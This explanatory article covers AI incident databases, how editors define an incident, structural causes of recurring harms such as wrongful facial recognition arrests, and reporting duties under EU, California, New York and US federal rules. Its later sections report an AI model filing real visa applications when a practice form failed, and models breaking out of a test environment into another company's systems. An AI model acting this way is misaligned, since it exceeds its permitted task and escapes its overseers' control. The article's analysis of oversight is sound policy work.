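# AI Incident Reporting and the Structural Causes of Harm

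## What incident reports record and what a structural cause is

AI incident reporting is the practice of recording occasions on which an AI system harmed someone, or nearly did, so that other people can avoid a repeat. Aviation and computer security have kept such records for decades, but researchers and volunteers only began compiling public collections of AI failures around 2018. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have since passed laws that require reporting. Most of these records describe single events. Harms that recur often have causes that outlast any one event, such as a release deadline, a sales target or a rule about who checks a machine's output. How much people can learn about these causes from a collection of event records is an open question.

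### One arrest at three levels

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. A shoplifter had stolen watches from a Shinola store in the city in 2018, and officers ran a blurry, low-quality image of the thief through facial recognition technology (FRT), which wrongly matched it to Williams. In *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents him, describes the arrest as the first publicly reported case of its kind. This account presents the arrest as an event, with a date, a system and a person harmed. Event-level reporting means recording harm in this form, one occurrence at a time.

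Detroit police also arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false facial recognition match. When she sued, the ACLU counted hers as the third known allegation of this kind against the department in three years and the sixth in the country. By June 2026 the national count had reached fifteen, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. These arrests form a recurring pattern, meaning a group of events that share a cause, a type of harm or a system. The count is probably too low, because defendants who never learn of a match cannot complain that it was false. Miami police ran 2,500 facial recognition searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests, and fewer than 7% of the defendants learned that the software had played a part, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in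 AI Incident Database's *Incident 815*. Most of the 186 may well have been the right people.

The third description covers what stayed the same from one arrest to the next. A structural cause is a lasting condition, such as an incentive, a deadline, a staffing level or a division of responsibility, that makes a class of harms more likely. The obvious candidates here are the rules on how much evidence officers need beyond a match, and the habit of not telling defendants about the match. According to a New York Times article held in AI Incident Database's *Report 3964*, Detroit changed its practice in 2024 as part of a settlement with Williams.

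The choice of level matters because it affects the remedy. Biometric Update's *ACLU takes aim at police use of FRT* quotes an ACLU article complaining that supporters of the technology often portray its failures as "unfortunate mistakes that are unlikely to recur". The ACLU sues police departments, so it is not neutral. Still, the claim that the mistakes are unlikely to recur was already hard to defend when seven cases were known, and it is harder to defend now that fifteen are known.

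### A working test

One test that helps separate structural causes from the other circumstances of an event is whether changing a condition would lower the rate of a whole class of harms. The test uses a rate because the number of harms also rises and falls with how much people use a system.

A different officer working under the same rules with the same image would quite likely have arrested Williams too. A sharper image from the shop would have spared only him. But a rule forbidding arrests without evidence independent of the face recognition match would affect every case in which police rely on the software, provided that officers obey it.

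Some reasonable remedies may not address the structural cause of a harm. Police have argued that warning officers about face recognition results is enough to prevent wrongful arrests. Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, replies that officers who heed the warning and take further investigative steps can make an unreliable result worse. This is plausible because the software looks for similar faces, so a witness may well pick the matched person from a line-up even if that person is innocent. If Wessler is right, the lack of a warning was not the structural cause.

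The software's accuracy is harder to classify. Most of the known victims are Black, and the ACLU ties the pattern to bias in the algorithms. Most algorithms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested did show bias, though the top-ranked ones now show very small differences between groups. Robert Dillon, the fifteenth person on the list, is white, so bias cannot be the whole explanation, and Biometric Update lists bad police protocol among the root problems. Still, better software would lower the rate of false arrests, so a technical defect can pass the test. Applying the definition also means asking why the organisation, here a police department, could buy the product and keep using it without anyone having to show that it worked on blurry images.

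Several conditions can pass the test at once, each to a different degree. The test also requires evidence about what would have happened otherwise, such as a comparison of departments before and after they changed their rules. Fifteen known arrests are too few to settle much of this. The structural explanation for Detroit is a good hypothesis, but nobody has measured how large the effect is.

The wider term, "structure", comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Writers had usually divided AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories draw attention to the last step in the chain of causes and to the one person who might have prevented the harm by acting differently. They added structure to cover the many situations in which the risk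 would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe two directions of structural influence. AI can change the environment in which people make decisions, for example by making a country's nuclear forces look vulnerable and tempting it to strike first. Existing pressures can also shape how people build and use AI, as when Uber engineers, anxious to impress a new chief executive, left a self-driving car's emergency brake switched off before a fatal crash in 2018. Incident reports are mainly relevant to the second direction, because in the nuclear case there may be no malfunction to report. A later essay, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, cautions that a category of "risks where structural causes are especially important"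 would have vague boundaries. It is therefore safer to look for structural causes behind any incident, including apparent accidents, than to treat structural incidents as a separate class.

### The four main public collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit. Anyone can submit a link to a published account of an alleged harm or near harm, and editors decide whether to file it as a new incident or add it to an existing one. By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached entry 1828. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) states that the database held 5,499 news reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, or about four per incident.

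The AIID, usually described as crowd-sourced, relies on a small group of contributors. Its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, has contributed 3,336 reports, according to the leaderboard in AI Incident Database's *About*. That is more than half of the 5,866 submissions that *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted in the first half of the year. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), which covers 148 new entries from May to July, Atherton explains that a cluster of incidents from Kosovo partly reflects a deliberate search through Kosovo's local press, and warns readers not to treat such clusters as frequencies.

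The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which is almost entirely automated. It takes clusters of news articles from a service called Event Registry, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. In September 2026 the OECD site showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards. This total is hard to compare with the AIID's, partly because one event can produce several entries when articles about it appear more than four days apart. Each record has a headline, an AI-written summary, a short explanation of the label, and data on harm, severity, place and the people affected. One record, OECD's *Faulty AI Facial Recognition Leads to Wrongful Arrest in Detroit* (2025), concerns another Detroit arrest, that of LaDonna Crutchfield, and notes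 that police dispute the role of AI.

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository grew from a list kept by Charlie Pownall, who worked in reputation management. Its editors select entries by hand from news, trade media and public submissions, and they include controversies as well as harms. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) puts its size in the hundreds of incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which compares the collections, reports that an entry classifies the risk, harm, sector, system and governance issues involved.

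The MIT AI Incident Tracker gathers no events of its own. The MIT AI Risk Initiative feeds AIID reports to a language model, which classifies them, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the total as 1,600 incidents. Each record gains labels from five schemes, which MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) lists:

- the severity of ten types of harm
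- the risk level under the EU's AI Act
- the cause, meaning the stage of the system's life at which the harm arose and whether anyone intended it
- one of seven broad domains of risk
- one of 24 narrower subdomains

When the tracker and the AIID show the same trend, then, this is one body of evidence and not two.

All four depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover, and slow harms rarely make the news. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows at most three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it. No claimant can afford to sue, and no reporter covers it. Simon Mylius, who works on the tracker, says in Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) that losses of privacy and rights are less obvious in any individual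 incident but add up to significant harm.

### One entry, field by field

The Williams arrest is *Incident 74* in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Besides the basic facts, an entry can include labels from outside sources. This one has labels from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, MIT, and a scheme named Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). The entry's main contents are as follows.

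| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Incident date | 30 January 2020 |
| Alleged developer | DataWorks Plus |
| Alleged deployer | Detroit Police Department |
| Allegedly harmed | Robert Julian-Borchak Williams; Black people in Detroit |
| Implicated system | AI-enabled decision support systems |
| Reports | 11, published from 2020 to 2024 |
| Editors | Sean McGregor, Daniel Atherton |
| CSET, first version | Problem: specification, assurance. Autonomy: high. End user: amateur. Public sector: yes. Data: biometrics, images, camera footage |
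| CSET, second version | Incident number only |
| GMF | Known goal: face recognition |
| MIT (classified by machine) | Domain: discrimination and toxicity. Subdomain: unequal performance across groups. Main cause: AI. Timing: post-deployment. Intent: unintentional |

No field covers police practice. The MIT label for the main cause is "AI", and the CSET label for autonomy is "high", which CSET defines as no human helping to carry out the action. Yet officers relied on the match and made the arrest. The attached articles contain more detail. One reports the Detroit police chief's statement that the software misidentifies people 96% of the time, and another covers the settlement. Careful reading of these articles can reveal the structural causes, which a researcher would miss by filtering the 1,800 incidents by field.

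One AIID entry, Incident 815, comes closer to describing a practice. This entry, the source of the Miami figures, groups wrongful arrests by police departments across the country and links to separate entries for two of the arrests. It is dated 6 October 2024, the day the Washington Post published its investigation, because a practice that runs for years has no single date. The entry groups these cases because the Post had already connected them.

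### What aviation has and the AIID lacks

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) took aviation as the model for the AIID. The US National Transportation Safety Board keeps a searchable database of accidents and lesser incidents with the location, weather, aircraft, operator and phase of flight. Its experts also investigate and, when they finish, add a report on the technical and human factors to the case record. McGregor credits this self-examination with part of aviation's safety record, citing an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Better safety systems and training also contributed to that fall.

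The AIID copied the catalogue but has no investigators. Its staff cannot demand logs from a company or question an engineer under oath, and it collects press articles instead of expert findings. This was partly a choice. The database began inside the Partnership on AI, whose board is split between technology companies and civil society groups that often disagree, and McGregor wrote that it "avoids providing top-down analysis or narrative". The founding paper uses the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which the AIID held as a single incident with 18 reports. People disputed how far technology or human factors were to blame, and the database kept their differing accounts together. The AIID is closer to McGregor's other model, CVE, a public list of software vulnerabilities that gives each flaw a number and leaves the analysis to others.

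The lack of an investigator is a serious gap when the cause is structural, because a reporter learns about an organisation's deadlines, staffing and internal warnings only if somebody talks or sues.

### Public databases and legally required reports

The organisation responsible for an AI system sends legally required reports to a government body, usually in confidence. The EU's AI Act requires reports from providers and deployers of high-risk systems and from providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a handful of frontier model developers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU and California define a reportable event differently, and that New York has adopted California's definition. Booth notes that only the most serious or safety-critical events qualify.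 Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the EU law trigger individual investigations but reach different authorities, none of which has a mandate to combine or publish them.

Neither American law would have required anyone to report the arrest of Robert Williams, since a police department and its facial recognition supplier are not frontier developers. The arrest is on record because newspapers covered it and a database that volunteers contribute to accepted it. But a company that files a report knows its own release schedule, who signed off and which warnings staff had raised. Reports required by law could therefore provide the evidence of structural causes that public databases mostly lack, if the law requires companies to include it and some authority reads the reports together.

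## Deciding what counts as one incident

An authority that wants to analyze many incident reports together must first decide what one report covers. A wrongful arrest is clearly one incident, but an editor could file a benefits system that wrongs families for years as one incident, one per family, or one per faulty rule. That choice limits what anyone can later learn about causes from the records.

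The AIID's editors decide by hand what counts as one incident. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and three colleagues (2024), all of whom have worked on the database or its labelling schemes, reviewed its 750 or so incidents and picked out those that were hard to handle under the editing rules. They describe four problems: harms with no clear start or end, near-identical harms that repeat, harms visible only in aggregate, and facts that nobody can establish. A difficult incident often has several of these problems.

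### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, mostly on low incomes, of benefit fraud, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). An algorithm that treated dual nationality as a risk factor helped select them. Some parents had only missed a signature or paid late. Families faced severe financial burdens, many children went into foster care, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

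The AIID records all of this as Incident 101, dated 1 September 2018, but the articles attached to it describe earlier events. Vice's *How a Discriminatory Algorithm Wrongly Accused Thousands of Families of Fraud* (2021) reports that 26,000 innocent families had been accused since 2013, and a Politico article describes a mother who received a demand in 2012 to repay allowances going back to 2008. The date probably reflects when the scandal became public. Paeth and colleagues add that it is unclear when the faulty components entered the process, or when harm of this kind ends.

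The current rules would give Incident 101 an earlier date. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to use the day of the event or, for an ongoing episode, the day harm first occurred, and to use the date of a lawsuit or first press report only as a fallback. It treats cleaning up old records as a separate project, and Incident 101 has kept its 2018 date. A researcher looking for a structural cause would ask what changed shortly before the harm began, and would search the wrong years if they trusted that date.

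The entry also leaves out causes of the scandal. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) lists harsh rules, rigid readings of the law, ruthless recovery of benefits, obstruction of legal procedures and a failure to act when people raised the alarm. These are mostly lasting conditions, and several could pass the test for a structural cause. The entry's summary includes only the algorithm and its use of nationality. That cause is well established, and Dachwitz's *Childcare benefits scandal* reports a fine of €2.75 million because the tax authority had used nationality data unlawfully for years. Two of the six articles attached to the entry are about a different algorithm, which the city of Rotterdam used on its own welfare recipients.

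### Repeated harm, aggregate harm and missing facts

A single system can harm many people in nearly the same way. Paeth and colleagues mention translation software that repeats the same gender bias across users, chatbots with so many users that even a rare error reaches thousands, and crashes of the same car model, where reports often lack the technical details needed to tell one crash from another. Investigators want as many of these repeats as possible because they suggest that a condition persists, but editors cannot keep up with reading, dating and labeling each one.

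Other harms appear only when a researcher compares groups. Incident 348, about YouTube's recommendations around the 2020 US presidential election, is based on *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden* (Bisbee, Brown and colleagues, 2022). Participants followed a sequence of recommended videos while the researchers recorded what the algorithm offered. According to *YouTube more likely to direct election fraud videos to users already skeptical*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, participants who doubted the election's legitimacy received about 12 videos on election fraud, compared with about 4 for those who did not.

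No participant could have noticed this alone, because 12 videos is only unusual when compared with 4. Paeth and colleagues think it is unclear whether the recommendations directly harmed any individual, and see the danger as the effect of polarised debate on society. The entry nevertheless lists one date, 1 November 2020, and one harmed party, YouTube users who were sceptical of the result. Its three reports all describe the same study.

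Some facts are missing from the entries because only the company has them. Others are missing because nobody knows them, either because the operator kept no logs or lost them, or because they concern whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect gaps even where the law requires companies to report. They argue that similar gaps have not stopped incident reporting in aviation or computer security, and recommend marking which facts are known and which are only likely.

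### Issues and variants

The AIID launched in 2020 with one category, the incident, and within two years its review queue had filled with reports that did not fit it. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed two more categories.

An issue is an alleged harm that has not happened yet, or that nobody has detected yet. The idea comes from CVE, the list of software vulnerabilities, which separates a weakness from any break-in that exploits it. An editor first checks whether a source describes a specific event. If not, the editor can file the source as an issue, which stays searchable. If an event follows, the earlier reports can support a new incident. In a blog post announcing the category, McGregor and colleagues cited as an example research showing that slight changes to a street sign can fool image recognition. This was not an incident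 because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

A harder case was facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at checkpoints for Palestinians. The AIID had received at least nine reports about it, but none described a known misidentification. The editors could have counted the system's existence as a harm to privacy. But an incident requires a harm that would not have occurred without the AI, and Palestinians might well reply that human guards would still impose harms of their own. The editors kept the reports in the database by filing them as issues. This helps people study structural causes, because an issue can describe a lasting condition before anyone can name a victim.

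A variant is a repeat of a known incident, with the same system, the same causes and similar harm. If the checkpoint software misidentified one person after another, the first case would become an incident and editors would list the rest as its variants. A variant doesn't need its own press report, and its number extends the parent incident's, as in AIID:101.2. McGregor and colleagues wanted variants to save labour, and also hoped to collect large sets of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use in safety tests.

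The variant is the AIID's nearest equivalent to a recurring pattern, but it is narrower. Suppose two police departments arrest innocent people after false matches from different companies' software. The second arrest is not a variant of the first, even if both departments routinely make arrests without independent evidence. The definition works better for patterns that come from a product than for those that come from an institution.

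### How editors apply the rules now

Variants seem to be little used. Neither Incident 101 nor Incident 348 has any. Atherton and McGregor keep the definition of a variant in their guide but don't report how many there are. They let editors open a new incident when merging would hide distinct actors, places or official responses. When the system behind either event is unknown, they prefer a looser "related incident" link, so missing information also reduces the number of variants.

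The AIID tends to give each case its own entry, as it does for three cases involving ChatGPT: that of a 16-year-old (Incident 1192), the suicide of a Montreal web developer (Incident 1535), and the death of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon (Incident 1783). Separate entries make sense because each case has its own history, and the product may have changed a good deal between cases while keeping its name. But Atherton's roundup also has a single entry, Incident 1585, for more than 8,000 people whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake. Counting entries gives each of the three ChatGPT cases the same weight as all the Discord bans together.

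The treatment of aggregate harm has become stricter, at least in the written rules. Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the AIID indexed harms to society as incidents. Under the 2026 guide, a study that reports a statistical disparity without identifiable events is by default an issue, not an incident. Incident 348 would probably be classified as an issue if submitted today. The evidence would remain in the database but would not be included in incident counts. Evidence of structural causes often comes from studies of this kind.

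Another rule in the guide has the opposite effect, letting editors keep a record of a whole campaign alongside records of single events within it, provided that each is useful by itself. They may attach the same article to both. Incident 815, on wrongful arrests, is an example. This preserves both levels, but anyone who adds up the entries will count some harms twice.

### Automatic linking and the SORT framework

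Software could do part of the editors' sorting. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tried to match news reports to existing incidents, using 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. Their program turns the title and text of each report into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same for every incident, and ranks the incidents by similarity. The best model put the right incident in its top three for 98.2% of test reports, against 58.4% for an older method based on shared words. (The paper calls its 475 test items "variants", but they are ordinary reports, an eighth of the total, and not evidence of how often editors use the category.)

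This would save time on a clerical task. It does not settle where an incident ends, because every report in the test belonged to an existing incident, and a ranking always puts something first, even if none fits. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that matching by text may miss causal mechanisms, and they did not test the program in the AIID's daily work. The database's own list of similar incidents, which is also based on text, gives some idea of the difficulty. For Incident 348, the list includes incidents about a toxicity filter, Facebook's delivery of adverts and biased sentiment analysis, none of which involves recommending videos.

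Mengesha and colleagues choose the unit of counting to fit the question. Their SORT framework has four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. An analyst combines these to ask how many risk events occur per period among subjects with that opportunity for harm. The subject may be a person, a conversation or a deployed system. Analysts can therefore ask several valid questions about the same harm, but they have to state which one they are answering with their figures.

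Their worked case is the number of conversations each year in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them. A language model searched the AIID for matching entries and estimated how many harms each one represented. It found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, while the estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot personas that appeared designed to promote harm. Six of the 12 entries concerned one person each.

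Exposure and press attention affect both rises, so neither is a good measure of the trend. Unlike the databases, SORT makes explicit what counts as one incident. Applying it will not reveal causes, and Mengesha and colleagues state that it will not identify new mechanisms of harm.

### One set of events, four counts

An invented example shows how much an incident count depends on what is treated as one incident. A benefits agency uses one system to score claims for fraud, and after three rule changes the system wrongly flags 20,000 people. Lowering the threshold for investigation accounts for 2,000 of them, treating a missing signature as fraud for 15,000, and removing a human check for 3,000. A database records all this as one entry. It also has 40 entries about four chatbots, each of which gave ten people dangerous dieting advice. Two of the chatbots gave this advice because their safeguards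 weakened in long conversations, and the other two because their makers never checked users' ages.

| Unit | Benefits system | Chatbots | Which looks larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1 | 40 | Chatbots, 40 to 1 |
| Systems | 1 | 4 | Chatbots, 4 to 1 |
| Causes | 3 | 2 | Benefits system, 3 to 2 |
| People | 20,000 | 40 | Benefits system, 500 to 1 |

Editing rules alone can change the number of entries. If the editors applied the variant rule strictly, each of the four chatbots would have one incident with nine variants beneath it, and the chatbot count would fall from 40 to four. If they also opened a linked record for each of the agency's rule changes, the count for the benefits system would rise from one to four, the same as for the chatbots.

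The count of causes is the least stable. Someone could trace all three rule changes to a single ministerial target for recovering money, and then the chatbots would have the higher count, 2 to 1. The count of people is more stable but doesn't reflect severity, so a claimant who gets an apology within a week counts the same as a dieter who dies.

Three-quarters of the false accusations came from the rule on signatures, so that is the rule to repeal first. This figure is the most useful one for identifying structural causes, but the table doesn't include it. To calculate it, a researcher needs the date of each rule change and the number of people flagged because of it. An AIID entry has only one incident date, and the guide's core fields identify who was harmed but not how many.

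### What each unit keeps and loses

The editors have a fair defence of broad entries. Paeth and colleagues argue that harms to society are among the most pressing to identify, and a database that required a named victim and an exact date would exclude many of them. Splitting the Dutch scandal into 26,000 entries would hardly help. Each entry would record a letter and a sum of money, but not the policy that produced the letters, and most of the families would have no published source to cite. The editors also warn against treating entries as frequencies, so people who do so bear some of the blame for misleading counts.

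Each choice of unit loses different information. A broad entry preserves the institutional story for anyone who reads the attached articles, but it obscures the order in which the rules changed and how many people each change affected. Separate entries for separate events preserve dates and actors, which can reveal that a harm continued after a company promised to fix it. Unless those entries are linked, however, readers can't see the condition they have in common. Grouping by system, as variants do, keeps what a developer could repair but omits practices that several developers or customers share. Counting people shows the scale of a harm and which groups bear it, but not why it happened. An issue can record a bad rule or incentive without linking it to a victim, but it isn't counted in the incident totals.

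Grouping by cause would kethe most structural information, but the causes must be established first, which is rarely possible from a press archive. A workable compromise, which the 2026 guide already permits, is a broad entry with a linked record for each documented change of rule. If each record also gave the number of people affected, researchers could recount the same events by person or by rule without the editors having to start again.

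## Deciding which events must be reported and what the report must explain

Editors of a public database can include whatever they find useful, but lawmakers must set a reporting threshold, the legal test an event must meet before someone has to report it. That threshold determines which reports an authority will receive. In July 2025, only China and the EU had made reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots and coding agents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since passed its own law, New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027, and US federal agencies began setting up a process in October 2026. These rules differ a good deal in scope, but most require a report only after harm has happened.

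### Two duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's *Article 73* applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning organisations that develop such a system or sell it under their own name. Exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring, robot-assisted surgery and remote biometric identification are among the high-risk uses on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Providers must report every "serious incident", which the Act defines by its result. The incident or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

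- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A breach of fundamental rights doesn't require injury, so the definition could cover a benefits algorithm that unlawfully singles out people by nationality, as the Dutch one did. The definition's exact scope is uncertain. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has complained about the confusion.

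A provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The limit falls to ten days for a death, and to two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a large-scale breach of EU law protecting individuals. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The causal question is whether the system led to the harm, and Article 73 does not require the provider to explain why it built, tested or sold the system as it did.

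It is hard to say whether anyone has to comply with Article 73 yet. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus did not change Article 73 itself, so the natural reading is that the duty is in force but covers almost no systems yet. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, listed incident reporting among the rules that lawmakers planned to delay.

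Older systems may be exempt for longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force's existing facial recognition software could therefore remain exempt from Article 73 for more than three years.

The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. Its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft nearly eight weeks late, and no final version seems to have followed.

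Article 55 places a separate duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most powerful kind, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. These providers must track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They must send these reports "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act for these models. The Commission has published a template and has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

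Providers can show that they comply with Article 55 by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code calls for a root cause analysis, which traces an event back to the conditions that produced it. This is the most promising part of the European rules for finding structural causes, but its usefulness depends heavily on how far back the investigator goes. After a model escapes from a test environment, for example, an investigator could stop at an open network connection or go on to ask why nobody had time to check it.

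### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
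- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and so materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the deception clause applies before anyone is harmed, so it is in effect a very narrow rule on near misses. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

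New York's RAISE Act has the same definition. An earlier version would have set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that RAISE and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, will cut the reporting window to 72 hours. Because the definition stays the same, officials will hear sooner about the same small set of events.

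### The federal process begun in October 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed real visa applications during a test. The task was to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the department processed.

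*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how fast the federal government moved after that. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and within days it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process. A day later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents.

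In these practices, a control incident occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and this undermines the safeguards that limit its task or keep humans in charge. It counts even if nobody outside the developer notices any effect. It does not count if an attacker directed the agent, for instance by planting instructions in a web page. A control near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. After an incident, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen controls before restarting the system.

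This is the broadest of the current regimes and includes the most complete questions about causes, but it is voluntary. Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, so it is unclear what happens to a developer that doesn't do what the task force says it "must".

### The rules side by side

| | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 and the Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE (from 2027) | Federal practices |
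|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Serious incident with one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Any of four critical safety incidents | Same as California | Control incident in training or evaluation |
| Near misses | No | No duty in the Act | Only deception that raises catastrophic risk | Same as California | Yes |
| Repeated minor harms | Only as a rights breach or widespread infringement | Only as a rights breach | No | No | Only if each one is a control incident or near miss |
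| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringement | Without undue delay | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk to life | 72 hours | "Immediately", according to the task force |
| Causal questions | Did the system lead to the harm? | Root cause analysis (Code) | Did the event cause injury or raise catastrophic risk? | Same as California | Root cause analysis and after-action report |
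| Who investigates | Provider, cooperating with authorities | Provider; the AI Office can open its own investigation | No assured independent investigation | Same as California | Developer |
| Publication | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | No assured sharing of findings | Same as California | Channels to three agencies, not the public |

The row on repeated minor harms shows where the rules are weakest for finding structural causes. A precursor is an earlier, often minor event with the same cause as a later serious one, and under these rules most precursors are never reported to an authority. In the invented example above, the dangerous dieting advice given to forty people would not be reported unless one of them became seriously ill. The fundamental rights clause is the main exception, because an unlawful practice can breach someone's rights without causing much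 visible damage.

Outsiders also learn little from the reports companies do file. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a think tank policy brief from September 2026, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators.

The Omnibus may improve this a little. When one company makes both an AI system and the general-purpose model it is built on, the Omnibus lets the AI Office enter premises, examine books, question staff and order the company to keep documents. The AI Office must also publish its non-compliance decisions and name the company. An inspector with these powers could find a release schedule, but would be looking for a breach of the Act, and a rushed release may not be one.

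### First case: a death

Suppose a 16-year-old dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. Article 73 would probably not apply even after 2027, because none of the Commission's examples of a high-risk use resembles general conversation. Article 55 might apply, because the definition of a serious incident includes a death that the AI leads to indirectly. But the provider would have to accept that its model played a part, and a company that expects a lawsuit from the family has good reason to dispute this.

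The death fits California's definition poorly. Nobody stole the weights, the model did not deceive its developer, and the developer had not lost control of it in any ordinary sense. One death, however terrible, is also hardly what lawmakers mean by a catastrophic risk.

Other deaths would be reported differently. If AI in a surgical robot kills a patient, the death falls under the EU's medical device rules, and Article 73 requires a report only where someone's fundamental rights are at stake. Once the high-risk rules apply, if an AI safety component in a power station fails and a worker dies, the provider will have ten days to tell the national authority. Even if all three companies had skipped the same kind of test for the same commercial reason, their reports would go to three different authorities, assuming the chatbot's maker filed one.

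### Second case: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills in-house when the models broke out of the test environment and into some systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI published a report and let an outside evaluator investigate.

California officials said that the incident fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI. A model had got out of its developer's control, but SB 53 counts loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The only other clause with much chance of applying covers deception, and it requires a material increase in catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the American definition. The incident fits the federal definition of a control incident much better, but the agencies published that definition three months later.

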